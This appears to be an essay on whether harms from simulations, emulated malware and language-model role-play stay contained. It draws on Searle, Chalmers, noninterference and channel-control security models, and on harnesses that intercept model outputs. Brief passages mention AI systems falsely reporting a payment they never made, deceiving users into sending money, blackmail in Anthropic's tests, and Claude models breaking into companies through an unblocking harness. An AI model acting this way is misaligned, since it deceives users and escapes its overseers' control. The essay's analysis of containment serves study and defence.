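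### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Many people's confidence that a simulation's effects stay inside it rests on examples like those in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle wrote that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm will "leave us all drenched", or that a simulated fire will burn down the neighbourhood.

Searle argued against the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally understand what it reads. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with English rules for matching one set of Chinese symbols to another. By following the rules, the man writes answers that pass for a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would understand nothing either, and that people who thought otherwise had confused simulating something with duplicating it.

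Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and it doesn't carry over to safety. People outside the room can read the answers and act on them. If someone asks which of two mushrooms is poisonous and gets the wrong answer, she may eat the poisonous one, whether or not the man inside understood the question.

In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1981) has three students argue about a simulated hurricane. Chris, a physics student, points out that the storm doesn't tear the computer's memory to pieces or flood the machine room. Sandy, a philosophy student, replies that Chris is looking at the wrong level, because the damage is in the structures stored in memory, and simulated people living there would find the storm real. Chris answers that it still isn't wet, and Sandy later admits that it is "pretty silly" to call the simulation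 a hurricane.

Sandy's stronger example is arithmetic. When Pat, a biology student, insists that a simulation is only a simulation, Sandy asks whether computers' calculations are fake too. Pat concedes that they are not exactly fake, because computers get the right answers, but denies that computers understand anything.

The concession matters for safety even if Pat is right about understanding. An emulated pocket calculator that adds 17 and 25 gets 42, and a shopkeeper who relies on it can charge a customer £42.

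The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that a simulation of X is itself an X exactly when being an X is what he calls an organizational invariant. This rule distinguishes simulated sums, which are real sums, from simulated storms, which are not real storms. Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* defines an organizational invariant as a property preserved by every change that preserves the system's causal topology, the pattern in which its parts affect one another, regardless of what they are made of.

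Flying doesn't depend only on causal topology, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air. Digestion doesn't either. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern, the system would eventually stop breaking down food. A feedback loop does depend only on causal topology, so a simulation of a system with a causal loop has a causal loop of its own.

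Chalmers used the rule to argue that consciousness is an organizational invariant, so a detailed enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. Searle's argument implies the opposite. The wrong answer about the mushrooms is dangerous whichever of them is right.

Encryption is a calculation, and simulating a calculation produces its actual result. When emulated ransomware encrypts a file in the guest, the file is therefore as unreadable as if the ransomware had run directly on hardware. An analyst who copied the file to the host would still need the key to read it. She loses nothing because the guest contains nothing she needs. Many companies, however, keep their customer databases on virtual machines. Ransomware that encrypted the only copy of such a database would do serious damage even if it touched nothing else on the host.

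Chalmers makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on a system's surroundings, such as knowledge. A woman who knows that a shop is open no longer knows it once the shop has closed, even if nothing in her brain has changed. Harm also depends on surroundings. The same ransomware, with the same causal topology, harms a company that relies on the guest's files but not a laboratory that doesn't. A simulation of a harmful process can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on its surroundings.

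### What an effect needs in order to happen

Text carries over from a simulation at least as well as arithmetic does. A sentence is a pattern of words, so it is the same sentence in ink, on a screen or in a character's speech. If a model writes a letter from Mara, the fictional clerk, anyone can read, copy or post that letter even though Mara doesn't exist. A program is also a pattern, so if a character writes a program that works, it will also work for the user who runs it.

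A threat that nobody meant can still frighten whoever decodes it, because harm depends on whether a real person receives the message. Hofstadter's students come close to this point when they discuss radio. Sandy describes a radio amateur who answers messages in Morse code and naturally assumes that there is a person at the other end. Pat objects that a real person is sending those messages, whereas there is no real storm behind a simulated one. Pat is right about the sender, but the objection doesn't address the receiver.

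We can sort effects by what they need in order to happen:

- **A physical medium.** Rain needs water, fire needs fuel and oxygen, and digestion needs food. A computer that simulates them provides none of these, so the effects stay inside the simulation, however detailed it is.
- **A reader.** Information, advice, threats, encouragement and lies can take effect as soon as someone reads them. The reader can also be another language model, such as one that labels answers for use in training.
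- **A harness.** Deleting a file, publishing a page and paying a bill require software that carries out what the output asks for. In an emulator, the code that imitates devices does this job.

People can change what a simulation affects by connecting it to other systems. If a building's managers connected a storm simulation to the sprinklers, the simulated storm would get people wet, though with water from the mains. A user can also make the connection herself by running a command from a chatbot's reply, as a harness would.

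Searle's example of a simulated storm leaves no one wet because there is no real water. Simulation is enough to contain effects like this, which need a physical medium. Most effects of malware and language models can pass out of a simulation, because they need only a person who reads the output or a harness, meaning software that connects the output to real systems.

### "I have transferred the money"

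A language model can produce a sentence in the same way every time, but the sentence's effects depend on who reads it and what the harness does with it.

Suppose a debtor in a novel makes a statement to a moneylender. Both characters are fictional, and no real bank balance changes. Readers do not take the novelist to be claiming that the statement is true. If they later discover that the debtor was lying, they have learned something about the plot and have no reason to accuse the novelist of lying.

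A shop owner who hates chasing late payments asks a chatbot to play an evasive customer so that she can practise. The chatbot writes an excuse for not paying. She knows there is no customer and no payment, so she doesn't send any goods. The exchange may still affect her, perhaps by making her better at recognizing excuses.

Lena is selling a camera online for £400. A fraudster uses a language model to message her in the role of an eager buyer. Lena believes the messages and sends the camera, but no money arrives. The model had no tools and only produced text, but Lena still lost her camera.

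In the fourth case, the harness includes a banking tool connected to a user's account. The model outputs a tool call for £400, the bank makes the payment, and the model then writes the sentence, which is now true. The tool call moved the money, so the payment would have gone through even if nobody had read the sentence. This is useful if the user asked the model to pay a bill, but if she asked for a story about a generous uncle and the model used a real account number, she has lost £400.

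A banking tool also lets the model mislead her in a new way, by writing that it has paid her rent when it never called the tool. She has good reason to believe an assistant that can make payments, so she may not find out until her landlord complains.

### The safety conclusion of the role-play account

Shanahan and colleagues end their paper on role-play with a similar example of lost money. They find it "somewhat reassuring" that a chatbot which seems to want to survive is only playing a character with that wish, but they warn against taking too much comfort from this. If an agent has deceived a user into sending real money to a real bank account, learning that the agent was playing a role will hardly console the user.

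Shanahan and colleagues warn that once role-play has real effects, through the user or through tools, it starts to matter much less whether an agent really acts for itself or only plays a character who does. The warning is striking because they also deny that a chatbot literally has beliefs or intentions, and hold that there is no true self behind its characters. Someone could take these claims as reasons to think there is nothing to fear.

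The distinction still helps predict behaviour, as in the story explanation of the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but it does not make a harmful action less harmful.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" claims that an agent playing a character with an instinct for survival could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat. This is too strong for an agent that has no tools and whose text nobody reads. It is much more plausible for the agents the paper discusses, which could send email, post on social media or use the internet without restriction.

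### A definition of having no effect on outsiders

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) precisely define what it means for a process to have no effect on people outside it, which they call noninterference. They model a system as a machine that changes state when a user gives a command and shows each user some output. A user can be a person or a program.

Let *w* be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w*. For a group of users *G*, let purge(*w*, *G*) be the sequence that remains after we delete every command given by a member of *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group, *H*, if for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

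view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, purge(*w*, *G*)).

In words, the members of *H* see exactly what they would have seen if the members of *G* had done nothing.

For example, let *G* contain only a malware sample and *H* only a neighbour on the same network. The malware encrypts a file and sends the neighbour a spam message, and then the neighbour opens her inbox. Purging leaves only the neighbour's command. If the network delivered the spam, she sees one message after the full sequence and none after the purged one, so the malware interferes with her. If a sink server inside the laboratory received the spam, her inbox is empty both times.

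That comparison covers only one sequence of commands, but noninterference has to hold for all of them, including those nobody thought to test. This standard is hard to meet, but a system that meets it protects the neighbour even if nobody knows what the malware is designed to do.

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, lists three implicit assumptions in the model: the system contains nothing sensitive at the start, information enters only through commands, and users learn things only through the system's outputs.

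Language models can violate the assumption about the starting state because their networks encode a great deal from their training text. A model might give a reader a dangerous method or a stranger's address that no other user had typed. Real computers can violate the assumption about outputs, since an emulated program that does a lot of calculation may slow down everything else on the host, and someone using the host could notice. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users can presumably learn things in ways their model doesn't describe.

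### Why a useful simulation keeps a channel

If noninterference applied to the analyst as well as the neighbour, the analyst could not do her job. Suppose that she belongs to *H*, and compare two runs, *w*₁ and *w*₂, in which everyone except the malware does the same things in the same order. In *w*₁ the malware encrypts every file, and in *w*₂ it sits idle. Once we delete the malware's commands, the two sequences are identical, so purge(*w*₁, *G*) = purge(*w*₂, *G*). It follows that, for the analyst *u*,

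view(*u*, *w*₁) = view(*u*, purge(*w*₁, *G*)) = view(*u*, purge(*w*₂, *G*)) = view(*u*, *w*₂).

An observer who sees the same thing whether the malware encrypted everything or did nothing has learned nothing about it from running it. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) treats each command an observer gives, together with the output she sees, as an experiment to find out what happened earlier. In a secure system, no such experiment can reveal anything done by those who must not interfere with her.

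People can learn from a simulation only if it affects them. A malware laboratory aims to let the analyst watch the malware run while completely protecting people outside.

Rushby calls this kind of arrangement channel control. A policy may let information pass from one party to another only through a particular intermediary. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. The body of each message has to go through an encryption unit, but the address goes through a bypass because the network must be able to read it to deliver the message. No other path may connect the private side to the network. The private side may send information to the encryption unit, which may send information to the network, but this doesn't entitle the private side to send anything to the network directly.

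In a malware laboratory, the analyst is the intermediary between the malware and her readers. The malware can affect what she sees, and she can publish a report, which might say that the sample contacts a certain server and encrypts certain types of file. People can read the report without running the malware. The malware can mislead her, for example by doing nothing suspicious while she watches, but its own output doesn't go to her readers.

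A chatbot's user reads the model's own words and often intends to act on them. The harness could completely prevent the model from affecting her only by showing her the same thing whatever the model wrote, which would make the chatbot useless.

Developers can put a filter between the model and the user. A channel-control policy can require every answer to pass through the filter, but it can't ensure that the filter recognizes harmful answers. Rushby notes that specifying what such an intermediary must do is a separate problem.

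Which effects can leave a simulation also depends on how much information its output can carry. If an automatic scanner reports only "malicious" or "clean", a program inside it can produce only two results. A false "clean" may have serious consequences, but the program cannot use the report to threaten anyone or explain how to commit a fraud. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, has 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 500 tokens, including a great many threats and workable instructions for fraud.

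### Whether the chance to intercept makes simulation protective

A defender of simulation can accept all this and still argue that simulation protects people by making containment possible, because an emulator lets its operator intercept everything the guest does. A program on a physical PC runs directly on the processor, whereas an emulated program can change the disk image only through the emulator's own code. That code can record the change, block it, alter it, or save a copy first so that the operator can undo it.

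We can't check noninterference by trying every sequence of commands, because there are infinitely many. Rushby presents a version of Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which replaces that task with three conditions on single steps. For each user, we group the system states that look alike to her. The system then satisfies noninterference if the following conditions hold.

1. If two states look alike to a user, her next command produces the same output in both.
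2. If two states look alike to a user and the system carries out the same command in both, the resulting states also look alike to her.
3. A command from someone who must not interfere with a user leaves the system in a state that looks the same to her as before.

Comparing two copies of the system shows why this is enough. Both start in the same state, but one carries out every command and the other skips the malware's. Condition 3 ensures that the neighbour still can't tell the copies apart after the first carries out one of the malware's commands, and condition 2 ensures the same after both carry out someone else's. When the neighbour looks at her inbox, condition 1 ensures that she sees the same thing on both copies.

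Proving these conditions for every type of instruction an emulator can execute proves noninterference for every program it can run, as long as the model includes every way of observing the system.

An emulator gives its operator the chance to intercept a program's effects, which helps explain why emulators are so useful to analysts. This doesn't show that simulated processes are harmless, because the operator has to use that chance. VirtualBox handled every write that Ragnar Locker made to the victim's files, but passed them on because the attackers had configured it to. Operators can also intercept a process's output without simulating anything, as GQ's gateway did with traffic from physical PCs.

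The argument might also apply to language models, because a harness handles every token before it can affect a file, a bank or a reader. A developer could build a harness that holds back every tool call and every sentence until something has checked it. When Claude models broke into real companies, their commands also went through a harness first, but it didn't block them.

The extended argument works well for tools, because a harness like CaMeL can block a payment to an unapproved account without interpreting the conversation that led to it. If the harness has no tools, an engineer may be able to prove that nothing the model outputs can alter a file.

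Condition 3 fails for a reader as soon as the harness displays a word, because the word changes what the reader sees. The harness can withhold the text, but deciding when to do so requires judging what the text means.

Role-play also differs from emulation because it doesn't create the opportunity to intercept. An analyst who moves malware from an emulator to a physical PC can no longer intercept each instruction. But a harness receives a model's list of payments before the bank does, whether or not the model is playing a character.
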